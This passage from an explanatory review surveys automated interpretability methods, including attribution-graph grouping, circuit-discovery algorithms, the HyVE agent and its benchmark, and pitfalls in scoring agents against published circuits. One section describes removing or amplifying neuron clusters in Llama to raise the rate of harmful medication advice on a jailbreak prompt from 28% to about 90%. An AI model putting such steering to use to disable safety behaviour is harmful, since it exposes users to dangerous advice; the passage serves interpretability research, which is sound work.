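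The researchers tested the descriptions on eight supernodes that people had grouped by hand for the Texas question. An expert wrote descriptions from the same evidence the language model received, and the same simulators scored both sets.

| | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input descriptions | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| Output descriptions | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The expert's and the model's scores differ widely on some supernodes, which the averages don't show. On the "say Austin" supernode, the expert's input description scored 0.665 and the model's scored 0.437. On the "state" supernode, the expert's output description scored 0.477 and the model's scored 0.810.

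The comparison gives the language model an advantage, because it wrote 20 descriptions of each supernode and kept the highest-scoring one. The expert would presumably also have scored higher with 20 attempts and the same feedback, so the tie on inputs doesn't show that the model writes a single description as well as the expert. The model's lead on outputs is large enough that it may remain in a fairer test, but the sample is only eight supernodes from one circuit and one expert.

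Arora and colleagues also ran the whole pipeline without the human-made groups. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a single cluster usually made little difference. But when they removed one called "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas" (93.4%), as if the computation had reached the state but could not continue to its capital. Removing one called "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

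These effects fit the labels, and removing just any cluster would not disrupt the answer, since most had little effect. But the human version had separate supernodes for "Dallas" and "Texas". Removing a cluster that combines them shows that something about the location matters, but not that the model first identifies the city and then the state.

### Steering harmful medical advice

In a more practical test, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt that sometimes causes Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. Other researchers had written roughly 150 variants of this prompt, with success rates from 0% to 88.5%. ADAG traced the model on all the variants and divided the neurons into 20 clusters. Arora's team then removed or doubled one cluster at a time on the original prompt, sampled 50 responses, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether they were harmful.

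Without steering, 28% of responses were harmful. Removing a cluster whose label described a safety redirect raised the figure to 88%. Doubling another cluster, which responds to a particular word in the prompt, raised it to 90%. Across the variants, stronger attribution to the safety cluster went with fewer harmful responses, and stronger attribution to the other cluster went with more. Without anyone specifying what to look for, ADAG therefore found groups of neurons that strongly affect whether the jailbreak works.

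Other labels were poor guides to what the clusters do. Removing the cluster labeled "medication safety deflection" reduced harmful advice to 0%, and removing the one labeled "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels. The model may need the first cluster to engage with the medical question at all, in which case removing it would prevent good and bad advice alike. Arora and colleagues suggest something similar for a third cluster, which seems to support following instructions in general.

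The percentages are also uncertain. The earlier researchers, using a different judge, measured a success rate of 5.5% for this prompt, compared with 28% here. Removing the safety cluster also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. The increase to 88% is too large for these problems to explain, but they may explain smaller differences between clusters.

### Grouping features from their descriptions

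Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried something much simpler. They use transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first writes a description of each feature from five exemplars and the tokens that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It then groups the descriptions in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes named supernodes.
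2. It reads the rest in batches of 50 and adds each feature to a supernode, starts a new one, or leaves the feature out.
3. It removes irrelevant supernodes, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

In each phase, GPT-5 mini also receives the prompt and the target model's three most likely next tokens. It never receives a feature's layer, its position in the prompt or its connections to other features. The cost is about $0.05 for a graph with 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585.

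The researchers compared their automated supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a supernode's description and tried to pick the feature description that belonged to it from a list of ten. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for the human groups and 80.8% for automated groups made from the top 50 features. In the other test, it tried to pick, from a list of ten passages, five that activate the supernode's features. It scored 81.8% for the human groups and 81.7% for the automated ones.

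The first test gives GPT-5 mini an advantage, because it formed its groups from the same kind of feature descriptions. People often group features by their role in the graph, as with the three "digital" features, and such a group can be correct even if the descriptions of its features aren't similar. The tie on passages is the fairer result. Neither test measures whether a supernode corresponds to a real step in the computation.

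Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 two-step questions like the one about Dallas, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. Their method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97. Of the other three, it missed relevant features in two, and the pruned graph contained none in the third. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying them raised it.

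This is good evidence that the method rarely misses an expected step. It is weaker evidence that the method rarely reports a step the target model didn't take, because every question had an intermediate step and GPT-5 mini could work it out from the prompt. A harder test would include prompts that the target model answers by a shortcut alone, to see whether GPT-5 mini still reports an intermediate step.

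### Screening a thousand graphs

Because the method is cheap, researchers can also use it to search for interesting behaviour. Patel and colleagues produced and annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. Annotating them at $0.05 each would cost about $50, while a person taking one to two hours per graph would need at least 1,000 hours. GPT-5.4 rated every graph on several criteria, and the researchers used the ratings to select ten for review. They found two of them interesting.

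One graph came from the prompt "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". The graph contained supernodes about rivers and streams, although the prompt never mentions water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the river features reflect planning. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, so these features could instead have helped the model choose "Fork". Suppressing them after "Fork" and checking whether the model still names a river would help distinguish the two explanations.

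The other graph came from a prompt whose answer was the category in which a film had won an Academy Award. Separate supernodes represented animation, documentaries and other categories, which suggests that the model was processing several possible answers in parallel.

Two interesting graphs out of 1,000 is a low yield, though nobody knows how many of the 990 unreviewed graphs were also interesting. Choosing the most surprising graphs also tends to collect labelling errors along with discoveries, because an incorrect label can make an ordinary graph look surprising.

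### Probe prompting

Exemplars show what activates a feature in general, which may not be what matters on a particular prompt. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) instead test each feature on new prompts related to the original. The idea came from several days of annotating printed activations by hand, according to the LessWrong post *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*.

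A language model identifies the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes about them with a similar structure. For the Dallas prompt, one probe is "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The program measures where each feature is most active in each probe, and then assigns it a role using fixed rules:

- A dictionary feature peaks on the same meaningful word in at least 80% of the probes.
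- A "say X" feature peaks on function words such as "is" or "the" just before a meaningful word, and sits in layer 7 or later.
- A relationship feature is spread thinly over many tokens.
- A concept feature peaks on several related words. This category also takes in most features that fit none of the other descriptions.

The program names a feature after the word it responds to or promotes, and merges features with the same role and name into a supernode.

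One feature shows why the probes are useful. On the original prompt, it was active on "is" (activation 3.6) and could easily be mistaken for a detector of that word. On the probes, it was active on "is", "as" and "the", and its highest activation, about 63, was on the "the" directly before "capital city". The program therefore labelled it "say capital".

On the Dallas graph for Gemma-2-2B, this process grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. The human version on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five supernodes. The automatic supernodes carried 53% of the influence that runs from the input tokens to the output, compared with 30% for the human ones. The higher share is unsurprising because the automatic version has more than 20 times as many features, and this difference in size makes the result harder to interpret.

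### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo's main test resembles the swap from Texas to California. In one case, the prompt concerns the state containing Fort Wayne, and Gemma answers "Indianapolis". When they suppress the Indiana supernodes and amplify the Minnesota supernodes from another graph, Gemma's answer changes to the beginning of "Saint Paul".

They compared these swaps with two controls. The first uses the same number of features in each layer, chosen at random from outside the relevant supernodes. The second uses the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer.

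| Type of question | Pairs | Labelled supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of characters | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters of pictures | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The supernodes beat both controls on every type of question. For each pair, the researchers tried up to seven combinations of supernodes and several strengths and kept the best result. They also gave the controls several attempts, so keeping the best result doesn't explain the gap. The low scores for founders and painters could be due to the grouping, the graphs or the transcoder.

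When Dallas was the target and the other 49 states were the sources, the automated groups succeeded in 40 cases and the human groups in 38. Human groups existed only for the Dallas graph, so the features to suppress came from the automated groups in both conditions, which makes this only partly a comparison between people and the program.

A successful swap also doesn't prove that the supernodes describe a two-step computation. The combinations can include features for the answer, such as "say Austin", and amplifying those could produce the new answer without changing the features for the U.S. state. Birardi and Paulo found that the intermediate and answer features worked best. The relevant evidence for a middle step comes from swaps that use only the intermediate features, but the overall success rates combine these with other swaps.

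The controls also revealed a general problem with suppression tests. In three of the four types of question, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did, though they did not redirect the model to the new answer. Losing the right answer is therefore only weak evidence that a supernode is labelled correctly, and a shift to one particular new answer is much stronger evidence. For the same reason, the amplification results from Patel and colleagues are more informative than their suppression results.

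Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can see why a feature was assigned to a group. But Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds using trial circuits and have not measured how much the results depend on those thresholds. The method also relies on a fixed list of 87 English function words, and it did not transfer cleanly to French.

### How a wrong label spreads

A mistake about one feature can change the explanation of a whole computation. Ameisen and colleagues came across one while studying how Haiku adds 36 and 59. A group of "lookup" features is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these features activate others that represent a sum ending in 5. From exemplars alone, the researchers had thought that a lookup feature represented the sum, because a number ending in 5 usually came next in the text where the feature was active.

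If that label had been kept, an annotator would probably have put the lookup features and the sum features in one supernode. This would have hidden the connection between them, and the graph would have seemed to go directly from the two digits to their sum.

A single layer of features cannot do this. A feature's input is the sum of a part that depends on the first number and a part that depends on the second. If $h(x, y)$ is the input for $x + y$, then

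$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input on $1+4$ and $2+3$. At least one of the terms on the right, the inputs on $1+3$ and $2+4$, would then also be positive, so, ignoring thresholds, the feature would be active on that sum as well. The model needs the lookup step to avoid this, and the wrong label would have removed that step from the explanation.

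An intervention on the merged supernode would probably not reveal the error, because suppressing either kind of feature disrupts the answer. Testing the individual feature on $16+19$ and $14+21$ would reveal it. Both sums equal 35, so a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active on both, while the lookup feature should be active only on the first. Patel and colleagues found that their own method's labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known structure.

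The three methods are vulnerable to errors at different points. Patel and colleagues group features by their descriptions, so a wrong description can put a feature in the wrong supernode and then distort the supernode's name. If the description of a feature like the one for "synergy" and Michael Jordan mentions only the more common meaning, GPT-5 mini could also leave the feature out. In probe prompting, the name helps to determine the group, so a misread peak makes both wrong. ADAG groups neurons before it names anything, so labeling errors don't affect the grouping, though a bad cluster can still lead to a vague or mixed label.

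In a large group, such as ten descriptions about Texas, one wrong description is unlikely to change the supernode's name. But an explanation of a path is correct only if every step is labeled correctly. If each of three supernodes has a 90% chance of a correct label and the errors are independent, all three labels are correct only 73% of the time.

### Fixed pipelines, not agents

ADAG, probe prompting and the method from Patel and colleagues are fixed pipelines. Language models produce their probes, descriptions and groups, but no language model uses a result to choose the next test. Even probe prompting's search for the right steering strength follows a set procedure. If two labels fit the same feature, none of the three methods has a step for writing a pair of prompts to test which label is better.

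Birardi and Paulo propose an agent of that kind as future work. It would have a limited number of actions and choose each intervention based on the result of the last one. They also suggest probes that differ only slightly from the original prompt, which should be better at exposing wrong labels. *Agentic Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lange, 2026) describes a project with a similar aim, in which agents would trace circuits by forming hypotheses about features, testing them with interventions and revising them. It sets out goals but reports no results. The agents that already choose their own interventions on circuits, such as HyVE, work with whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than the nodes of an attribution graph.

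## How does an agent test a claim about one part of a circuit?

HyVE, the agent that Khan and colleagues introduced in June 2026, receives a list of the attention heads and MLP layers that matter for a task and must work out what each one does. Since 2023, algorithms have automated much of the process of producing such lists.

### Finding the circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) described the routine that circuit researchers were already following. Researchers choose a behaviour, such as GPT-2 Small continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and a way to measure it. They then decide how finely to divide the model and patch one connection at a time to see which ones matter.

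Patching takes a long time, so the researchers automated it with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the model's output, and at each component it replaces the value of one incoming connection at a time with the value from an altered prompt. If this barely changes the model's predictions, ACDC deletes the connection. On the task with years, it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

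ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. If $e$ is the value a connection carries and $L$ measures the behaviour, then

$$L(e_{\text{altered}}) - L(e_{\text{normal}}) \approx (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{normal}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}.$$

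One backward pass gives the derivative for every connection, so scoring the whole model takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. But the estimates can be poor. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they correlated only weakly with the results of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and tended to be about twice as large.

The formula goes wrong because it assumes that the effect grows in a straight line. Suppose $L = 2e - e^2$ and the patch raises $e$ from 0 to 1. The slope at 0 is 2, so the estimate is 2, but the true change is 1. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature introduced by the layers after the patched component. They correct the estimate $\hat\Delta$ with a second-order term:

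$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = \hat\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the activation and $H$ contains the second derivatives of $L$. In the example, the correction is −1, which gives the right answer. The size of the correction relative to the estimate (here 0.5) can also be used to detect unreliable estimates. If it is close to 1, even the sign of the estimate may be wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that applies the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82%.

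The usual measure of a finished circuit is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

The quantity $m$ is how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. Its value is $m(N)$ in the full model, $m(C)$ when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ when nothing does. A circuit with $f = 1$ reproduces the full model's preference. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to switch off both did well on MIB. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition.

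A circuit can be perfectly faithful even if nobody knows what any of its components does. Conmy and colleagues left researchers to work that out in a separate step, which HyVE is meant to automate.

### HyVE's loop

HyVE investigates one component at a time. It starts with some of the target model's inputs and outputs, the list of components in the circuit, and its conclusions about any components it has already studied. It does not receive a description of the task.

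1. HyVE plans an observation, then writes and runs Python code to carry it out. At this stage it can read activations and attention patterns but not change them.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about what the component computes, which tokens or positions it uses, and what it contributes to later parts of the circuit.
3. It plans an intervention, such as ablation or patching, and writes down the result it expects.
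4. It writes and runs the code for this experiment. If the code fails, HyVE can read the error message and try again, up to a limit of five attempts.
5. It decides whether the result supports or refutes the hypothesis. Its instructions are to prefer "refute" when the result is ambiguous.
6. After a refutation, it states which claim failed and returns to step 2. If it has no supported hypothesis after three rounds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

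HyVE receives a list of five role tags only after it has studied every component, so it can't simply fit its hypotheses to the tags. It then gives each component a tag and a one-sentence description, summarises how information flows through the circuit, and infers the task.

The third step has a weakness. Khan and colleagues describe the plan as specifying what would support or refute the hypothesis, but HyVE's prompt only requires a prediction of what should happen if the hypothesis is right. This is a poor test if other hypotheses lead to the same prediction. For example, "Ablating this head will make the answers worse" is true of most components in a circuit, whatever they do, because components are usually included in the circuit for having an effect.

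### A patch in the running-fraction circuit

The two-layer transformer that computes the running fraction of "x" tokens has two components to explain, an MLP layer (L0_MLP) and an attention head (L1H2). Given "c x a", the model returns 0, 1/2 and 1/3.

HyVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, first compared the MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, which were 0.04 to 0.07 from each other. HyVE then proposed that the MLP marks whether each token is an "x", in the same way at every position.

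This hypothesis predicts exactly what should happen if someone replaces the MLP's output at one position. For "c x a", the predictions are:

| Intervention | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Give "x" the MLP output for "c" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Give "c" the MLP output for "x" | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The later positions make this a demanding test, because if the MLP instead wrote the final fraction for its own position, the first patch would change the second output but leave the third at 1/3.

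HyVE ran patches in both directions. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 presumably means the output changed as much as it would have if the token itself had changed. HyVE accepted the hypothesis and later correctly tagged the MLP as "indicator".

A test that covers only part of a claim can miss an error in the rest, as happened with the attention head L1H2. An agent correctly described the head as combining the marks from earlier positions into a running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends more to positions with an "x". The head attends equally to all the positions it combines. If it gave "x" twice the weight of other tokens, its weighted average of the marks at the third position of "c x a" would be 2/4, not 1/3.

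The validation plan that Khan and colleagues quote for this head would not have revealed the mistake. The plan was to replace the head's output with its average output and measure whether the effect varied with the running fraction. That tests whether the head contributes to the fraction, but not how it distributes its attention. Comparing the head's attention on "x" and on other tokens would have been a better test of the extra claim.

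### Building circuits with known answers

The correct roles in this example come from a program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns short programs, written in a language called RASP, into transformers. The compiler turns operations that change each position separately into MLP layers, and operations that combine information across positions into attention heads.

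Compiled transformers are unusually easy to interpret. Most of their weights are zero, and no features are in superposition. In the compiled running-fraction program, the residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark for "x", and one holds the fraction.

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. During training, they ran the transformer on one input but gave a component the activation it had on another. They made the corresponding change in the program and trained the transformer to match the program's output. They also patched components outside the intended circuit and penalised any change in the output, since otherwise a head outside the circuit could perform part of the computation. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained model.

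InterpBench also tests the circuit-finding algorithms. ACDC did well on its models, as did a version of attribution patching that uses gradients from several points between the two activations. Plain attribution patching did poorly. Syed and colleagues had found that it outperformed ACDC overall, but they judged both methods against circuits that people had found by hand, which they acknowledged were imperfect.

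Khan and colleagues used 84 InterpBench models to create AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the 163 circuit components to a step in the original program and wrote a description of its role. They also gave each component one of five tags:

| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
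| Indicator | Marks whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises information from several positions | Attention | 32 |
| Router | Moves information from one position to another | Attention | 11 |

They left out a well-known circuit for completing sentences with the right name, because an agent might remember the published explanation.

In the running-fraction circuit, HyVE swapped an MLP's output between two inputs, which is almost the same operation that Gupta and colleagues used to train these models. Patching therefore probably gives cleaner results here than in a model that wasn't trained to respond to it in a particular way.

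### How good were the explanations?

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE with four language models. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged every component description as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and every task description as right or wrong. The researchers kept the lower of the two scores. The judges agreed well with human raters on a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Code success is the share of code executions that ran without an error.

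| Model running HyVE | Tag accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because simple guessing also scores well. Choosing "mapper" every time would be right for 72 of 163 components, or 0.44. A stronger baseline uses each component's name, which shows whether it is an MLP or an attention head, and each tag belongs to only one of those types. Choosing "mapper" for every MLP and "aggregator" for every head would be right 104 times, or 0.64. Qwen scored only 0.03 higher than this and Claude 0.15 higher.

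Description quality is a better measure of whether HyVE identified what the component does. The best score, 0.59, means the average description was only slightly better than partly correct. The difference between Claude and Gemini is too small to matter, and the two judges disagreed on which was better.

Task accuracy is an easier test, since an agent can often work out the task from the examples. HyVE is even instructed to trust the examples over its conclusions about the components when the two conflict.

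On 31 tasks, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, ran on the same Claude model as HyVE but without HyVE's fixed stages. Both agents had a task accuracy of 0.77, although Claude Code intervened on the target model in only 15 cases. In four others, it inferred the task without loading the target model. HyVE did better on tags and component descriptions, which suggests that its fixed stages helped with this harder work.

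The full benchmark cost $147.55 with Claude and $33.81 with Gemini, or about $0.91 and $0.21 per component.

### Where investigations fail

The three proprietary models usually formed reasonable hypotheses. On a sample of 17 components, one of the researchers judged 16 of each of these models' hypotheses to be fully supported by the model's observations, compared with 7 of Qwen's. Qwen often added details it had no evidence for.

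More of the problems came from the tests. In a circuit that detects spam keywords, an agent proposed that an MLP recognises spam by combining information from earlier tokens. It planned to patch the MLP at the positions of spam words, ablate one neuron, and look for a drop in performance. These tests could not show whether the MLP used earlier tokens, and in fact it checks each word separately.

Two human raters gave GPT-5.4's validation plans an average of 1.71 out of 2, followed by Gemini's (1.41), Claude's (1.24) and Qwen's (0.71). These scores are rough, since the raters agreed only modestly on this measure (a kappa of 0.37). GPT-5.4 had the most trouble running its plans, however, and nearly half its code executions failed. Across the four models, common mistakes included giving arrays the wrong shape, misusing the supplied functions and miscounting positions because of the special token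 at the start of the input.

An agent that can't complete its test may run out of attempts without a supported hypothesis. This happened more often with GPT-5.4 than with the other proprietary models, while Claude left the fewest components unresolved. But Claude's plans were weaker than GPT-5.4's, and a weak test is easier to pass, so the reliability of a supported hypothesis depends on how good the experiment was.

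Khan and colleagues tested whether the stages were useful by removing the observation stage from one version of HyVE and the validation stage from another.

| Model | Description: full | No observation | No validation | Task: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
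| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Validation improved Claude's and Gemini's descriptions by 0.07 and 0.06, but GPT-5.4's and Qwen's by only 0.01. This fits the findings that GPT-5.4 often failed to run its tests and Qwen often planned poor ones. Claude's and Gemini's gains suggest that experiments can help explain circuit components, even though Haklay and colleagues found no consistent advantage for their agent over one-shot explanations.

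### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tested HyVE on a circuit in an ordinary language model. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) had studied how Llama-3-8B completes sums such as "12+30+25=" without writing out any steps. They found that the model can do this even if tokens exchange no information about the particular numbers in layers 0 to 14. Attention heads in layers 15 and 16 then carry the numbers to the last token, where all the remaining computation takes place.

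A version of the model restricted to this sequence still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. The researchers could remove 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 and keep an accuracy of 95.5%. The restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, so the circuit explains plain sums but not arithmetic in general.

HyVE received ten components: the five remaining heads, three later MLP layers and two later heads. Khan and colleagues established reference roles for them using interventions on 99 sums. The clearest case was L16H21, which carries the first number. Removing its output reduced accuracy from 100% to 19.2%. Patching tests its role more directly. Replacing its output on "12+30+25=" with its output on "50+30+25=" should change the answer from 67 to 105. In their tests, such patches produced the predicted answer 98% of the time.

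The third number is harder because three heads can carry it. The table shows the model's accuracy after the researchers removed the output of one or more of these heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| L15H31 | 98.0% |
| L15H3 | 74.7% |
| L15H3 and L15H31 | 41.4% |
| L15H3, L15H31 and L16H1 | 12.1% |

L15H3 is the main carrier, and L15H31 and L16H1 are backups. Claude's investigation of L16H1 is the best published example of HyVE correcting itself. Claude saw that L16H1 attends to the third number and proposed that it was the main carrier. It predicted that removing the head would reduce accuracy, but accuracy did not fall, so it rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that L16H1 was a backup that would matter only when the other two heads were removed. Removing all three heads reduced accuracy more than removing only L15H3 and L15H31. The attention pattern fitted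 both hypotheses, so Claude needed the interventions to tell them apart.

Khan and colleagues deliberately included four components that appear to contain the answer but have little effect when removed. They look important under the logit lens, which converts an intermediate result directly into next-token scores. For the head L28H18, the right answer was among the three highest-scoring tokens on 45.5% of prompts, but removing the head left accuracy at 100%.

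Three people rated the descriptions, and the researchers used the majority verdict:

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest description quality on AgenticInterpBench but did worst here, often because it treated a logit-lens signal or a pattern in token positions as proof that a component caused the answer. Ten components from one circuit aren't enough to rank the models, but the reversal is a reason to doubt that success on the benchmark carries over to ordinary models.

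The reference roles may also be incomplete. Khan and colleagues call the MLPs in layers 29 and 31 redundant, and the evidence they list comes from intervening on each one separately. The same test would make L16H1 look redundant too. Each MLP might be able to compensate for the loss of the other, in which case removing both would reduce accuracy. An agent that discovered this could lose points for disagreeing with the reference.

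### When components depend on one another

Testing components one at a time can be misleading, as the heads for the third number show. Removing L15H3 lowers accuracy by 25.3 percentage points and removing L15H31 lowers it by 2.0, for a total of 27.3, but removing both lowers it by 58.6. An agent that tests the heads separately therefore misses more than half of their combined effect.

Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. Ten components form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. One circuit that Haklay and colleagues studied has 64 heads, which form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three. Their agent, like HyVE, analyses each component separately. HyVE can still intervene on several at once, and its earlier conclusions can help it choose which ones to combine. But if an earlier conclusion is wrong, it may lead HyVE to choose later experiments poorly.

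Both agents also rely on someone else to supply the circuit. An algorithm that scores each component by its individual effect could easily leave out a backup like L16H1. If it left out L15H3 instead, HyVE would be unlikely to remove that head when testing the others. Zhang and Wang's correction wouldn't solve this, because it improves the estimate for each component but leaves out interactions between them. Measuring these interactions would require a separate calculation for every pair of components.

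AgenticInterpBench provides little evidence about how well agents handle this problem. Its circuits average 1.94 components, and some have only one. The training method also discourages backups. It requires that patching a component change the output exactly as it would in the program, so another component can't make up for the change. It would be useful to add circuits with two copies of the same step, either of which is enough to produce the right answer. An agent that tested only one copy at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

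## Does agreement with published circuits show that an agent is right?

HyVE's benchmark uses small transformers trained to follow known programs. In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true answer, so the obvious check on an agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and compare its explanation with theirs. Haklay and colleagues ran this check in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and concluded that it can be seriously misleading.

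They took six circuit analyses from the literature:

| Task | Model | Example prompt | Answer | Components listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 18 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | Same format | Mary | 14 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 | 12 |
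| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | The Chief Executive Officer → CE | O | 8 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 XL | A list of coloured objects, then "What color is the pencil?" | blue | 27 |
| Entity tracking | LLaMA-7B | The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q … Box F contains the | apple | 64 |

The Claude-based agent has three tools: attention patterns, activation patching and the logit lens. Once it has described every component, Claude groups them by function. The agent made 6,382 tool calls across the study.

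The researchers used GPT-5 to score the results on three measures, including whether each description matched the published role and whether the groups matched the published groups. The agent and the one-shot version both looked competitive with the human experts, and neither was consistently better than the other. Parkhamchuk and Payne had a similar result on SAE features, where their agent only matched one-shot labels. These ties could mean that the extra experiments achieved little, or that the scores can't measure what they achieved. Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to doubt the scores.

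### The indirect-object circuit

Most of their evidence concerns the task with Mary and John. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained how GPT-2 Small chooses the name, using 26 attention heads in seven classes. The model is fairly good at the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured its accuracy at 79.7%. In outline, the circuit works like this:

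1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one. They write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream.
2. Two other kinds of head provide a similar signal by a different route. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the position just after it, and induction heads at the second "John" attend to that position.
3. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads ("S" is for subject) attend to the second "John" and use these signals to turn the next group of heads away from both mentions of him.
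4. Name-mover heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The model also has negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. It is unclear why it has them, though one hypothesis is that they guard against overconfident mistakes. Wang and colleagues said that their tests supported the explanation overall but pointed to remaining gaps. Haklay and colleagues' version of the circuit has 18 heads in six groups.

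### One head, investigated by the agent

Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is a name mover. The agent first looked at the head's attention patterns. In three example prompts, the head attended from the final "to" to the recipient's name with a weight of 0.81 to 0.87.

It also had results from the logit lens. Leaving out a rescaling step, this multiplies the head's output $o$ by $W_U$, the matrix that turns the residual stream into next-token scores, and converts the scores into probabilities:

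$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,o).$$

For head 9.9, the recipient's name often had a probability above 0.9. This shows which token the head's output points to, but not whether the model needs the head.

The agent then proposed five hypotheses, including that the head promotes the recipient of a gift, that it promotes whoever isn't acting, and that it promotes the name mentioned first. To distinguish between them, the agent tried other verbs, swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and patched in the head's output from other prompts. It concluded that the head promotes the person who isn't acting, but only for human names, not for companies, planets or stars. Removing the head's contribution lowered the probability of the right name by only 0.08 to 0.16, perhaps because two other name movers do the same job.

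This is close to the published role, and the test with companies goes beyond it. But the agent also claimed that the head encodes position rather than identity, because patching did not transfer particular names. That claim seems to conflict with the logit lens result, in which the head's output pointed to one particular name. The agent left this claim out of its closing summary, so a judge who compared only the summary with the published label would miss it.

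### When the published label is wrong

A comparison with experts assumes that the experts were right. Haklay and colleagues examined cases where the agent disagreed with the experts and found some of the published labels doubtful. One head labeled a "previous-token head" attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of 150 texts. The previous token may still be its most common target, so the label isn't baseless, but an agent that accurately described what the head did in the other 58% of texts could lose points for it.

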